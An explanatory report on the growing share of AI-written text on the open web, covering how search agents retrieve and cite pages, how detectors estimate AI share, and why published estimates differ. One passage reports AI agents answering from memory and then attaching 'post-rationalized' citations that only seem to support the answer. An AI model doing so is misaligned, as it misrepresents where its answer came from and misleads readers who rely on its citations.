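# The reliability of the open web as AI-generated content grows: measurements, provenance and forecasts

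## What does it mean for the open web to be reliable?

The open web is the part of the World Wide Web that anyone can read, and a crawler (a program that fetches pages automatically) can copy, without a login or payment. It includes government sites, encyclopedias, newspapers without a paywall, shops, forums and many small sites with few visitors. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a growing share of what appears there has been AI text, which is text that a language model wrote or substantially edited. Over the same period, people have begun to read the web through language models. An AI search tool searches the web and writes an answer with citations. An agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps, searches the web and reads pages as it works.

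Models write more and more of the pages from which other models take their facts. The amount of AI text on the web doesn't settle whether the web can still be trusted, because that also depends on how facts get from pages into answers.

### From a published page to a cited answer

*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of why models with search tools fail to use the evidence available to them, tests models on which club the footballer Bernardo Silva plays for. This is a good question because Silva left Manchester City for Real Madrid, so a model whose training ended before the move has outdated information and has to look up the right answer.

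Newspapers report Silva's transfer and somebody updates his Wikipedia article, but years of older pages still name Manchester City. A search engine then has to find the new pages. Google's *How Search works* describes three stages, crawling, indexing and serving results, and says that not every page gets through each stage. There is no central registry of web pages, so Google's crawler finds new ones by following links from pages it already knows or by reading sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners submit. It skips pages behind a login and pages whose owners have disallowed crawling.

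Indexing means analysing the pages the crawler fetched and storing the results in a database. At this stage, Google groups pages with similar content and picks the most representative one to be considered for its search results, so fifty near-copies of one agency report may appear as a single page. When a user enters a query, the engine ranks the matching pages using, by Google's account, hundreds of factors, including the user's language and location. Silva's club is an easy case because there are plenty of good pages about it. An obscure question may fall into a data void, where few good pages exist and the engine returns poor ones.

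An agent handles the last stage. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined this stage using 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with controlled tests of the same companies' models. The model first decides whether to search, and models differ widely in how often they do. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A model that searches turns the prompt into one or more short queries and often refines them after seeing the first results. ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 page addresses per prompt on average, and DeepSeek's about 14. Ten domains supplied 21% of ChatGPT's search results and 32% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube were prominent in both and absent from Claude's.

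The agent then grounds its answer, which means basing it on retrieved documents instead of the model's memory. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the method began as retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model drew on a fixed index of Wikipedia, and a system called WebGPT extended it to browsing real web pages. If all goes well, the agent opens Silva's current article, finds Real Madrid there, and answers with a link to the page.

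AI models that search the web don't always base their answers on the pages they find. In one experiment in *Retrieved but Not Read*, the model Gemma never opened a page. Amani and colleagues split answers into individual claims and found that at least 15 to 20% of the claims matched nothing in the cited pages or the other search results, so they probably came from the model's memory. For ChatGPT, these unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. Language models did the scoring, and human raters only roughly agreed with them, so the gap is more reliable than the exact scores.

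### Reliability and the quantities behind it

Reliability here means the chance that an answer drawn from retrieved pages is both correct and supported by the page it cites. Suppose an agent is asked which club Silva plays for, and the correct answer is Real Madrid. If the agent answers correctly from memory but links to an article about Silva's childhood, the reader can't check the answer against the citation. The agent could also answer "Manchester City" and link to an old profile that supports it, but the answer would be wrong because the profile is out of date.

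To support a claim, a citation has to do more than link to a page on the right subject. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) grades relevance and support separately. One layer checks whether each main claim cites a document that exists and is on topic, and another checks whether the agent has claimed more than the document proves. An answer has to pass both to count as reliable, but it doesn't have to pass the harder test of whether the cited page actually produced the answer. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* summarises earlier research which found that up to 57% of citations in retrieval-based answers were "post-rationalized", meaning that the model answered from memory and then attached a page that seemed to match. Such an answer can still be correct and properly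 supported, but it is little evidence of what the web contributed.

On this definition, the open web's reliability depends on which questions people ask and which agent looks up the answers, so it has no single value. Six quantities connect reliability to the amount of AI text.

The AI share of pages newly published in a given period (the flow) changes first. The AI share of all pages in a crawl at one date (the stock) follows slowly because old pages stay online. If a stock of 1,000 pages includes 20 of AI text, and 100 new pages are added, 40 of them AI text, the flow is 40% AI text but the stock goes only from 2% to 5.5%. The real web has the same lag. Researchers usually sample it from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of regular web crawls. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used this archive and found signs of AI authorship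 on 10% of English pages in July 2026, but on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The flow is harder to measure than the stock because, according to Pew Research Center, only 10 to 15% of pages in a crawl sample carry a publication date in their code.

Neither share measures exposure, meaning what searchers or agents actually see. Exposure matters because a page that no search returns cannot mislead them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) approximates exposure with PageRank, which is in effect the share of time a surfer clicking links at random would spend on a domain. About 900 very central domains hold 4.2% of the pages in the study but account for 30.2% of this exposure, and AI text is less than half as common there as on the least central domains. PageRank is only a proxy for what search engines show.

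*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) measured how many sites in a web archive and in search results are AI-dominant, meaning that language models wrote most of their prose with little human input. Such sites made up 20.9% of those sampled from Common Crawl and 13.6% of those Bing linked to for 10,000 how-to queries. The lower share in Bing is consistent with search ranking filtering some of them out. But the Common Crawl figure is from 2026 and the Bing figure is from 2025, so growth over that year may explain part of the difference.

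After exposure comes the error rate of the pages shown. If *a* is the AI share of exposure, the rate is

*e* = *a* × *e*(AI) + (1 − *a*) × *e*(other),

where the two terms in brackets stand for the error rates of AI pages and of all other pages. If those two rates are equal, *a* drops out of the result altogether.

Reliability also depends on how widely errors are shared. Corroboration is support for a claim from sources that did not get it from one another, so ten pages that rewrite one mistaken report provide none. Two site owners can also publish the same false date without copying each other, because both asked the same model. The last quantity is how well the agent checks, including whether it opens the pages, compares them, notices their dates and looks for the original source.

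### A worked example

Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions by reading three pages, taking the majority answer, and citing a page that agrees with it. The citation always supports the answer, so reliability is the chance that the majority is right. If each page is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³. For *e* = 10%, this is 2.8%, so reliability is 97.2%. The numbers below are invented, and each row changes one thing from this starting point.

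| Situation | AI share of pages shown | Share of pages that are wrong | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: AI pages and other pages err equally often | 20% | 10% | 97.2% |
| The AI share doubles | 40% | 10% | 97.2% |
| AI pages get worse and are now wrong 30% of the time | 20% | 14% | 94.7% |
| All three pages repeat one source | 20% | 10% | 90.0% |
| The agent reads only the first page | 20% | 10% | 90.0% |
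| One citation in ten fails to support the answer | 20% | 10% | 87.5% |

In the second row, doubling the AI share leaves reliability unchanged because the new pages are as accurate as the ones they replace and their errors are just as independent. If AI pages were wrong only 5% of the time, doubling their share would raise reliability slightly, from 97.7% to 98.2%. In the last four rows, reliability falls even though the AI share stays the same. In the single-source row, no individual page has become less accurate, and reliability would fall just as much if human writers had all reworded the same press release.

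The example is crude because real agents don't just count votes, and with more than two possible answers, independent mistakes would be spread across different wrong answers and be easier to outvote. It also assumes that each quantity can change without affecting the others, whereas in practice more AI text could well bring more errors, or more shared ones. Finding out whether it does would require measuring the errors themselves, because a count of AI pages doesn't show them.

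### Search spam and content farms before 2022

Bad pages built to attract search traffic are much older than ChatGPT. *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2004) described "web spam", pages that exist only to mislead search engines, and noted that machines had generated some of them. *Detecting Spam Web Pages Through Content Analysis*, by Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, used a collection of 17,168 judged pages, 13.8% of which were spam. The survey *Web spam detection* gives a range of 6 to 22% across studies. By 2020, Google's systems were finding 40 billion spammy pages a day, according to the company's *Detecting spam to bring you relevant and reliable results*.

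Content farms did something similar with human labour. The best known, Demand Media, owned the how-to site eHow. Shaver (2010), in *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms*, describes how an algorithm generated titles based on what people searched for, what advertisers would pay and what was already online. Freelancers then turned the titles into some 6,000 articles and videos a day. Nicholas Spangler, a laid-off newspaper reporter, tried the work for *In Demand* (2010), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. His first piece, on the medicinal uses of a plant, took three hours and earned him $15. He consulted no doctors and thought the result "possibly wrong". He soon began looking for easy topics and skimping on research.

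Demand Media's business depended on exposure. CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy* reported that 60% of traffic to its site eHow came from Google. In February 2011, Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced a ranking change against low-quality and copying sites that noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. That November, Mangalindan's *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?* (2011) reported that Demand's search referrals had fallen by 20%, and freelancers who had once seen tens of thousands of new assignments a day now saw 500 or fewer. The ranking change left existing articles on the web but reduced their exposure, and once exposure fell, Demand offered far fewer new assignments.

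Language models have mainly lowered the price of producing web pages. He and Govindan had a budget of $300 for using models to write new text for 1,172 test sites of about 15 pages each, or under two cents a page, compared with Spangler's $15. Commercial website builders can now produce a whole site from a short description, and many of the AI-dominant sites that He and Govindan found share an owner. The text has also become fluent, which makes it harder to detect with the methods of early spam filters, which looked for pages with odd statistical properties.

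Price also affects which questions get answered. The media scholar Clay Shirky told Spangler in 2010 that Demand Media could grow only as long as it found questions worth answering for money. "At a certain point," he said, "the time-value of money suggests a limit." At two cents a page, many more questions are worth answering. The additional questions are the obscure ones, where data voids are most likely and an agent has the fewest other pages to compare.

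## How can anyone tell how much web text was written by AI?

Most web pages carry no trustworthy record of who or what wrote them. Some developers put a watermark, a hidden statistical signal, into their models' text, but a page without one may still be AI text. Researchers therefore rely on detectors, which are programs that estimate from the wording whether AI wrote a text. To estimate the share of AI text from the number of flagged pages, they need to know the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of AI text it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of human text it flags.

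### Two kinds of detector

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples. Web researchers most often use Pangram, whose maker sells access to it and offers a smaller version that anyone can download. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) outlines how developers build such a classifier. They collect text that people wrote before 2022, when few writers used language models, and have a language model rewrite each piece while keeping its content. Because each human text has an AI counterpart on the same subject, the classifier can't succeed just by learning which subjects models write about. Training adjusts the classifier's weights until it can tell the two groups apart. Pangram's developers used millions of texts from dozens of fields and kept adding examples close to the boundary between the groups, where mistakes are most likely.

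The finished classifier gives any new text a score. Open Pangram's scores run from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and the user picks a cut-off. For their Pew survey, Bestvater and colleagues counted every page that scored 0.2 or more.

Binoculars, a detector that Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues published in 2024, needs no labelled examples. It uses two ready-made language models, usually Falcon-7B and a version of it tuned to follow instructions. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so a program can check how probable each word in a text was. Perplexity summarises these probabilities, and is lower the better the model predicted the text. AI text tends to have low perplexity because language models write by choosing words that such models rate as probable.

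Perplexity alone is unreliable because text on some subjects is hard to predict no matter who writes it. Binoculars therefore also calculates cross-perplexity, which measures how badly one of its models predicts the words the other would have chosen at each point. The score is perplexity divided by cross-perplexity (strictly, the ratio of their logarithms). A low score means the text is about as predictable as a model's own choices would be, and Binoculars flags text that scores below a cut-off, commonly 0.902. The median page scored 0.86 on test sites that He and Govindan built in 2025 with website builder Wix's AI tools.

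This method can wrongly flag human-written text that language models predict very well. He and Govindan's system made this mistake with a site that hosts the Bible, because the Bible is so common in training data.

### From flagged pages to an estimate

When AI text is rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can be wrong in a large share of its flags. He and Govindan give the example of a web where 5% of sites are AI-dominant and a detector finds all of them but also flags 1% of the other sites. Out of 1,000 sites, it flags the 50 AI-dominant ones and about 10 of the remaining 950, so about a sixth of the flagged sites are wrongly flagged. If 25% of sites were AI-dominant, the same detector would flag all 250 of them and about 8 others, and only 3% of its flags would be wrong.

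To estimate a share, though, nobody needs to know which flags are wrong, only how many. Let *p* be the true AI share, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. The flagged share *q* consists of the AI pages that the detector catches and the human pages that it flags by mistake:

*q* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*),

or in words, true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate). Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen correction.

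Bestvater and colleagues found that Open Pangram flagged 10% of English pages in July 2026 as showing signs of AI authorship. This raw share can be corrected for the detector's errors. Open Pangram also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which can serve as its false-positive rate. Visokay and colleagues found that it caught 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text in labelled test sets, which can serve as its sensitivity. The corrected share is then (10 − 1) / (72.5 − 1), or about 12.6%. At that share, 1,000 pages would include 126 of AI text and 874 written by humans. The detector would flag 91 of the AI pages and 9 of the human ones, which adds up to the observed 10%.

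This is only an illustration, because the two teams used different cut-offs and the result depends heavily on the inputs. If sensitivity were 50%, the estimated AI share would be 18.4%. If sensitivity stayed at 72.5% but the false-positive rate were 4.5%, it would be 8.1%. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the flags would be no evidence of any AI text.

### Measuring false positives on old web pages

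Visokay and colleagues measured the 4.5% used in that last calculation. They set open Pangram's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of the human text in a test set, then ran it on pages from 30 Common Crawl archives dating from January 2019 to the end of 2021. Capable language models had written almost nothing on the web by then, so nearly every flag must be a mistake. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language.

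To check whether some of the flagged pages were early machine text, the team ran Pangram 4, a commercial version, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that open Pangram had flagged. The false positives also clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

False-positive rates vary by detector and type of site, so a single rate for the whole web would be misleading. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 5.2% of old English-language pages on .com domains and 2.2% on .edu domains, while Binoculars wrongly flagged 3.0% on .com and 4.9% on .edu. Open Pangram's rate was highest, at 7.9%, on the most central domains. The team deliberately oversampled those domains, so Open Pangram's overall rate of 4.5% is probably too high for a typical page.

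The team used labelled test sets to measure sensitivity, the share of AI text a detector catches, because old pages contain no AI text. They left out any test set that overlapped with a detector's training data. Including those sets would have raised open Pangram's apparent sensitivity from 72.5% to 89.9%, and the corrected estimate would then have understated the AI share by about a fifth.

Visokay and colleagues put all this into a Bayesian model, which treats the error rates as uncertain rather than fixed. The model starts with plausible ranges for each detector's error rates and for the AI share of each type of page, defined by language, length, kind of domain and centrality. It then finds which combinations fit the test results and the flags on 5.1 million pages. This produces a range for the AI share that includes the uncertainty about the detectors. Finally, they weight each type of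 page by how common it is in the crawl.

For English pages, the model combines open Pangram with Binoculars by multiplying probabilities. If each detector misses 30% of AI pages, for example, the model estimates that both miss 9%. This is correct only if their errors are independent. On 1.77 million old pages, both detectors falsely flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if false positives were independent. On AI text, however, they tended to miss the same pages, with a correlation of 0.27 on the main English test set. The model therefore gives too much weight to a page passing both detectors, which, according to the paper, biases it toward understating the AI share.

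A more serious weakness is that Binoculars performs close to chance on real web pages, according to the fitted model, although it caught between 34% and 73% of AI text in the test sets. Of the pages that open Pangram flagged in the latest crawls, Binoculars flagged only 8 to 13%. So the estimate uses two detectors but depends mostly on open Pangram.

### Judging a site from 15 pages

He and Govindan deal with error in a different way. If one language model wrote most of a site, a detector that is usually right about single pages will be right about the site once it has seen enough of them. The method has four steps:

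1. Collect pages from a site and extract the main text, without menus and footers.
2. Discard pages that are not in English, have fewer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), consist mostly of lists or other non-prose, or largely repeat other pages on the site.
3. Run Binoculars on 15 of the remaining pages and record the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th percentile of the scores.
4. Feed these nine numbers to a simple classifier, which decides whether the site is AI-dominant.

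The classifier was trained and tested 30 times, with different random splits, on 10,000 sites archived in 2014 and 1,172 copies of such sites in which language models had written new main text. In 90% of runs, it wrongly flagged at most 0.12% of the human sites and missed at most 1.5% of the AI-dominant ones. With one page per site instead of 15, it missed up to 15.2%. It missed about 2 to 3% of the sites that two commercial website builders generated in 2025, which it had not trained on. Of 328 sites whose human text a model had only polished, it flagged one to three per run.

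This accuracy requires leaving out many sites. Of about 357,000 sites in the recent Common Crawl sample, only 117,000 had 15 usable pages. A site where people write half the articles and a model writes the rest will probably count as human. The result is also a share of sites, which can differ a lot from the share of pages.

### Short, foreign and mixed texts

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, compared four detectors (Binoculars, Desklib, DivEye and the commercial Pangram v3) to choose one for a study of newly archived pages. They used texts of different lengths, from different models and in five languages, with and without web-page code around them. Binoculars flagged every plain text by GPT-4o but only 88.6% of the same texts inside web-page code. DivEye failed in most languages other than English. Pangram v3 made no mistakes on texts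 of more than 50 words, and the team chose it. After choosing it, they applied for and received a research grant from its developer to use it. The newest OpenAI model in these tests was GPT-4o, so the results are weak evidence of how well the detectors work on the models of 2026.

Short texts contain too little evidence for a detector to classify them reliably. In Dolezal and colleagues' tests, the detector Binoculars flagged 35% of human texts of up to ten words as AI-generated, and 17.9% of those between 11 and 50 words. Most surveys therefore drop short pages. Visokay and colleagues required 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, which excluded 42% of the page captures in the archive. Their figures leave out individual comments, reviews and social media posts.

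AI text in languages other than English is harder to detect than Dolezal and colleagues' results suggest. On a larger multilingual test set, Visokay and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 36.3% for open Pangram, half its sensitivity in English, and 70.8% for Pangram 4. The AI text in that set came from models from 2023, and more than half of the non-English pages in their web sample were in languages that none of their test sets covered. Translation is another problem, because it is unclear what a detector should report when a person writes a page in Polish and a model translates it into English. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations outside the detector's scope.

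When people and language models write a text together, it is less clear whether the text counts as AI-written. One test set in Visokay and colleagues' study contains 258 such texts, with a record of how much the model contributed to each. Open Pangram flagged 94% of them and Binoculars flagged 34%. Binoculars did not flag more than half of the texts in which a model had written over three-quarters of the words, while the Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which a model had written less than a quarter of the words. Two surveys of the same pages could therefore report very different AI shares if they used different detectors, partly because the detectors differ in how much AI involvement they respond to.

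### When detectors agree

Researchers often check one detector against another. Bestvater and colleagues ran 62,370 pages through both open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 3.3, which agreed on 96% of them. That figure overstates how well the detectors agree, because both classified most pages as human-written and would have agreed on most pages by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61.

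Detectors from the same developer may also share training data or methods, and then they make the same mistakes. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that open Pangram had missed, but only 4% of those open Pangram had caught. They left Pangram 4 out of their model because including it would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

Agreement between competing products is more informative. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. The paper shares two authors with Pangram's technical report. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles, with a kappa of 0.764. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, Pangram labelled the article AI and GPTZero labelled it human. Nobody knew who had really written the articles,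 so the comparison can't show whether Pangram flagged too many or GPTZero too few.

### Ageing

By September 2026, Binoculars had largely stopped working on text from the newest models, even though it doesn't learn from any particular model's writing. He and Govindan used Wix's overhauled website builder to generate 67 new sites, and their method identified none of them as AI-dominant. The median page now scored 0.97, well inside the human range.

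They then built seven test sites with each of nine models released in 2026. The method missed every site from Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3 and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol) but detected most of those from DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5.

Pangram, a commercial detector, did far better than Binoculars. He and Govindan gave it 660 blog posts from the new Wix sites and 660 human-written pages from 2014, and it classified all 1,320 correctly. Even with the best single cut-off on its score, Binoculars would have classified only 62.5% of them correctly. But classifying 100,000 sites cost about $300 with Binoculars and would have cost over $100,000 with Pangram. He and Govindan therefore kept Binoculars for their survey and treat its results as lower bounds.

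A detector's perfect score on posts from one website builder doesn't guarantee that it will catch text from other models. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Nakajima and Mizuno, who don't sell detectors, had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. Pangram 3.3.2 wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. The share of rewrites it passed as human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the newest in the study. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 at the end of September 2026, and its successor may do better.

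Nakajima and Mizuno also trained detectors to see how detectors age. Each flagged about 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the model version they were judging caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. Those trained only on earlier versions from the same company still caught at least 85% of rewrites from 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6% from GPT-5 and 3.8% from Muse-Glimmer. These two versions also differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. A detector can therefore work well for many model releases and then fail at the next one, so its age in months is a poor guide to its accuracy.

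Retraining detectors helps, but one trained only on the latest OpenAI models caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites, which is a problem on the web, where pages written by GPT-4 are still online. Running all 23 specialised detectors side by side caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts as AI-written. A single detector trained on a mixture of all versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

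Updating detectors for new models also takes time. Ren and colleagues found that Pangram flagged only 34% of scientific abstracts written by GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on March 5, 2026, although detection was near-perfect for older models. The rate rose considerably with an update in May. Pangram itself had reported a rate of 99.5% for GPT-5.4, and Ren and colleagues suggest that differences in text length and prompts may explain the gap.

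In experiments by Ren and colleagues and by Nakajima and Mizuno, detectors with up-to-date training examples still separated AI text from human text almost perfectly. For now, detectors fail mainly because their training or calibration is out of date. But Ren and colleagues note that, mathematically, no detector's accuracy, averaged over human and AI text, can exceed (1 + *d*)/2, where *d* measures how far apart the two kinds of writing are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If *d* fell to 0, every detector would be guessing.

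### How ageing can imitate a plateau

Suppose a researcher samples newly published pages every year with the same detector. Its false-positive rate stays at 1%, but its sensitivity falls as writers move to newer models. The figures here are invented:

| Year | True AI share of new pages | Sensitivity | Flagged share | Share after correcting with year 1 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 36.6% | 40.0% |
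| 2 | 45% | 80% | 36.6% | 39.9% |
| 3 | 50% | 72% | 36.5% | 39.9% |

If a detector misses more of the text written by newer models, the measured AI share can stay flat while the true share rises by ten points. The correction formula doesn't help, because it still uses the detector's sensitivity from year 1. The distortion is strongest in samples of new pages. It builds up more slowly in samples of all existing pages, where most AI pages come from older models that the detector can still recognise.

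This may already have happened. In He and Govindan's data, the AI-dominant share of newly archived sites rose for years, then dipped in the second half of 2025. They suspect newer models caused the dip.

In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), the marketing agency Graphite reported that the AI share of new English articles had been flat since early 2025. Detector ageing is a weaker explanation for this plateau. Graphite used three commercial detectors, Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero, and tested them on 6,000 articles it had generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On average, each detector missed less than 2% of them. Pangram has trouble with GPT-5.4, but that model appeared only in the last month of the sample, so it can't explain a plateau of more than a year. Graphite didn't test drafts that people had edited, so a shift toward edited drafts could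 still hide some growth.

Changes in human writing can raise estimates of the AI share even when the amount of AI text hasn't grown. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on human abstracts from 2010 and tested them on later ones, all from before ChatGPT. The share of human sentences that their detector recognised as human fell from 85.9% for 2010 to 73.4% for 2020. A popular method based on word frequencies estimated the AI share at 15.1% for 2020, when the true figure was about zero. People who read a lot of AI text may also begin to write like it, which would further increase the share of human text flagged as AI.

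A rise in flags can mean more AI text or more false alarms, and the two are hard to separate. Visokay and colleagues' main model allows each detector's error rates to shift once, after 2021, and then holds them constant. If sensitivity kept falling through 2025 and 2026, the model would understate recent growth. In a pilot, they instead let the false-positive rate drift, and the estimate for the latest crawls ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed, compared with about 24% in the main model.

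Researchers can track a detector's sensitivity by generating text with each new model. False positives are harder to track, because measuring them requires recent text that people certainly wrote. Ren and colleagues know of no way to get such text except to pay writers and make sure they don't use AI.

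## How much of the web is written by AI now?

Published estimates of how much of the web is AI text range from 10% to 74%, mostly because researchers counted different things. The lowest is the share of English pages that Bestvater and colleagues flagged as AI text in July 2026. The highest comes from Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software. Law (2025) reported in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* that 74.2% of the new pages Ahrefs checked contained some AI text.

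| Source | Population | Unit | Date | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of main text | Page | August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | 24% AI text (English-only pages: 32.8%) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | Page | July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% AI text |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Page | July 2026 | Open Pangram | 35% AI text |
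| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English sites | One page per site | Mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | 35% AI text |
| Graphite | New English articles | Article | Early 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 50% mostly AI |
| He and Govindan | English sites new to the archive | Site | January to July 2026 | Binoculars, on 15 pages per site | 20.9% AI-dominant (lower bound) |
| Law | New English pages | One page per site | April 2025 | Ahrefs' own | 74.2% some AI text, 2.5% entirely AI |

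### New pages, old pages and articles

Old pages lower any estimate of AI's share of the whole web. The Pew survey's figures are 10% for all English pages and 35% for those dated after ChatGPT's release. These are consistent if about a quarter of the pages in the crawl are newer than ChatGPT. That is a rough guess, because few pages carry a date, and those that do are probably blog posts and news articles more often than shop pages.

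Bestvater and colleagues point out that Dolezal and colleagues also found 35%. The match is weaker support than it seems, because the two teams measured different quantities. The Pew figure is an average over more than three and a half years of dated pages, including early 2023, when AI text was still uncommon. The figure from Dolezal and colleagues is the share among pages that the Internet Archive first captured in a given month around mid-2025. Those pages can include older writing, because the archive may first capture a page long after its publication.

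Graphite looked only at articles. Each page needed at least 100 words, a publication date and article markup, which is code that identifies a page as an article to search engines. It also had to pass Graphite's own page classifier. These criteria leave out shop listings, forum threads and contact pages. Sites that add article markup probably care more than most about search traffic, and they have the most to gain from cheap text, but Graphite didn't test this.

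Visokay and colleagues' results also suggest that articles contain more AI text than other pages. They estimate that 30.2% of pages with 300 words or more contain AI text, compared with 15.2% of pages with fewer than 150. Some of that difference may be an artefact of their model, which assumes that detectors catch AI text equally well at every length.

Graphite's estimate seems to depend less on the choice of detector than on the choice of pages. The agency's first study, described in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), used a single detector, Surfer, on 65,000 web addresses. That study also found that AI and human articles had been roughly equal in number since late 2024. Switching to three detectors lowered the estimated AI share by only 3.3 percentage points on average.

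Estimates also depend on whether a survey counts every page on a site or only one. He and Govindan found 18 AI-dominant sites that shared one advertising account. Each covers a narrow subject, such as eggs, and together they have over 290,000 posts. A random sample of articles can include any of those posts, so the network counts as much as thousands of ordinary sites. In a sample with one page per site, like that of Dolezal and colleagues, it counts at most 18 times. If sites that publish a lot use AI more than others do, this difference in sampling would help explain why Dolezal and colleagues found 35% in mid-2025 when Graphite found about half.

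### Some AI text or mostly AI text

The 74.2% from Ahrefs includes any page on which its detector found some AI text. The detector classified only 2.5% of pages as entirely AI text, 25.8% as entirely human and 71.7% as a mixture. Law breaks down the mixed pages, but it is unclear whether the percentages refer to the mixed pages or to all pages. Depending on the reading, AI text made up more than 40% of the content on between 28% and 39% of new pages. That is close to the 35% from Dolezal and colleagues, who sampled new sites at about the same time.

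Counting any trace of AI text makes an estimate very sensitive to false positives. Suppose a detector checks a page in 20 passages and wrongly flags 1% of human passages, independently. It will wrongly report AI text on 18% of pages that people wrote without AI. If it wrongly flags 5% of human passages, the figure is 64%. Law gives no error rates for the detector, which Ahrefs was about to launch as part of a product.

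Other detectors find far fewer mixed texts. In Graphite's sample of articles from 2020 to 2026, GPTZero classed 6.4% as mixed, and Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9%. About 28% of those articles predate ChatGPT, but even if all the mixed ones came after its release, GPTZero's share for the later articles would be under 9%. Most of the gap between that and the 72% for the Ahrefs pages probably comes from how the detectors define and recognise mixed text, since the difference in samples can hardly explain so large a gap.

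He and Govindan set a much stricter test by counting only AI-dominant sites. Their 20.9% figure appears to cover only the 2,839 sites whose earliest sampled page dates from the first half of 2026. Of all 117,069 sites in their sample from 2020 to 2026, 7.3% were AI-dominant. The 7.3% figure is the fairer comparison for the 13.6% they found among sites in Bing's results, because the Bing sample also mixes old and new sites.

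The AI-written share among new sites rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to a peak of 25.0% in early 2025. The later drop to 20.9% is unlikely to be chance, because the margin of error for 2,839 sites is about 1.5 points either way. A failure to detect text from newer models could explain it. The method may also overstate the share. A site needs 15 usable pages to enter the sample, so among very new sites the method favours those that publish quickly, and these may use AI more.

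Many sites that use AI aren't AI-dominant. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14% of them, the later pages looked clearly more like AI text than the earlier ones. When the researchers shuffled the pages' dates at random, only about 1% of sites showed such a shift. Some of the 14% had switched almost entirely to AI text, while others still published a good deal of human writing.

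### Two surveys of the same archive

These distinctions don't explain the largest disagreement. Bestvater and colleagues found AI text on 10% of English pages in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for August. Both studies sampled Common Crawl, counted old and new pages together, included AI-edited text, and relied mainly on open Pangram. The difference in dates explains very little, because the share of English pages with AI text was rising by about 0.9 percentage points a month.

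Correcting for detector errors doesn't explain the gap with Pew either. If open Pangram has a sensitivity of 72.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.5%, it must have flagged about 27% of pages to produce the corrected AI share of 32.8%. The fitted model seems to assume a higher sensitivity. Visokay and colleagues report that open Pangram's sensitivity exceeds its false-positive rate by 97 points for some English pages, so its sensitivity must start at 97% or more. The model then lowers it to about 93% for recent pages, which would make the flagged share about 34%. Either way, before any correction, open Pangram flagged roughly three times the share of pages that it flagged for Pew.

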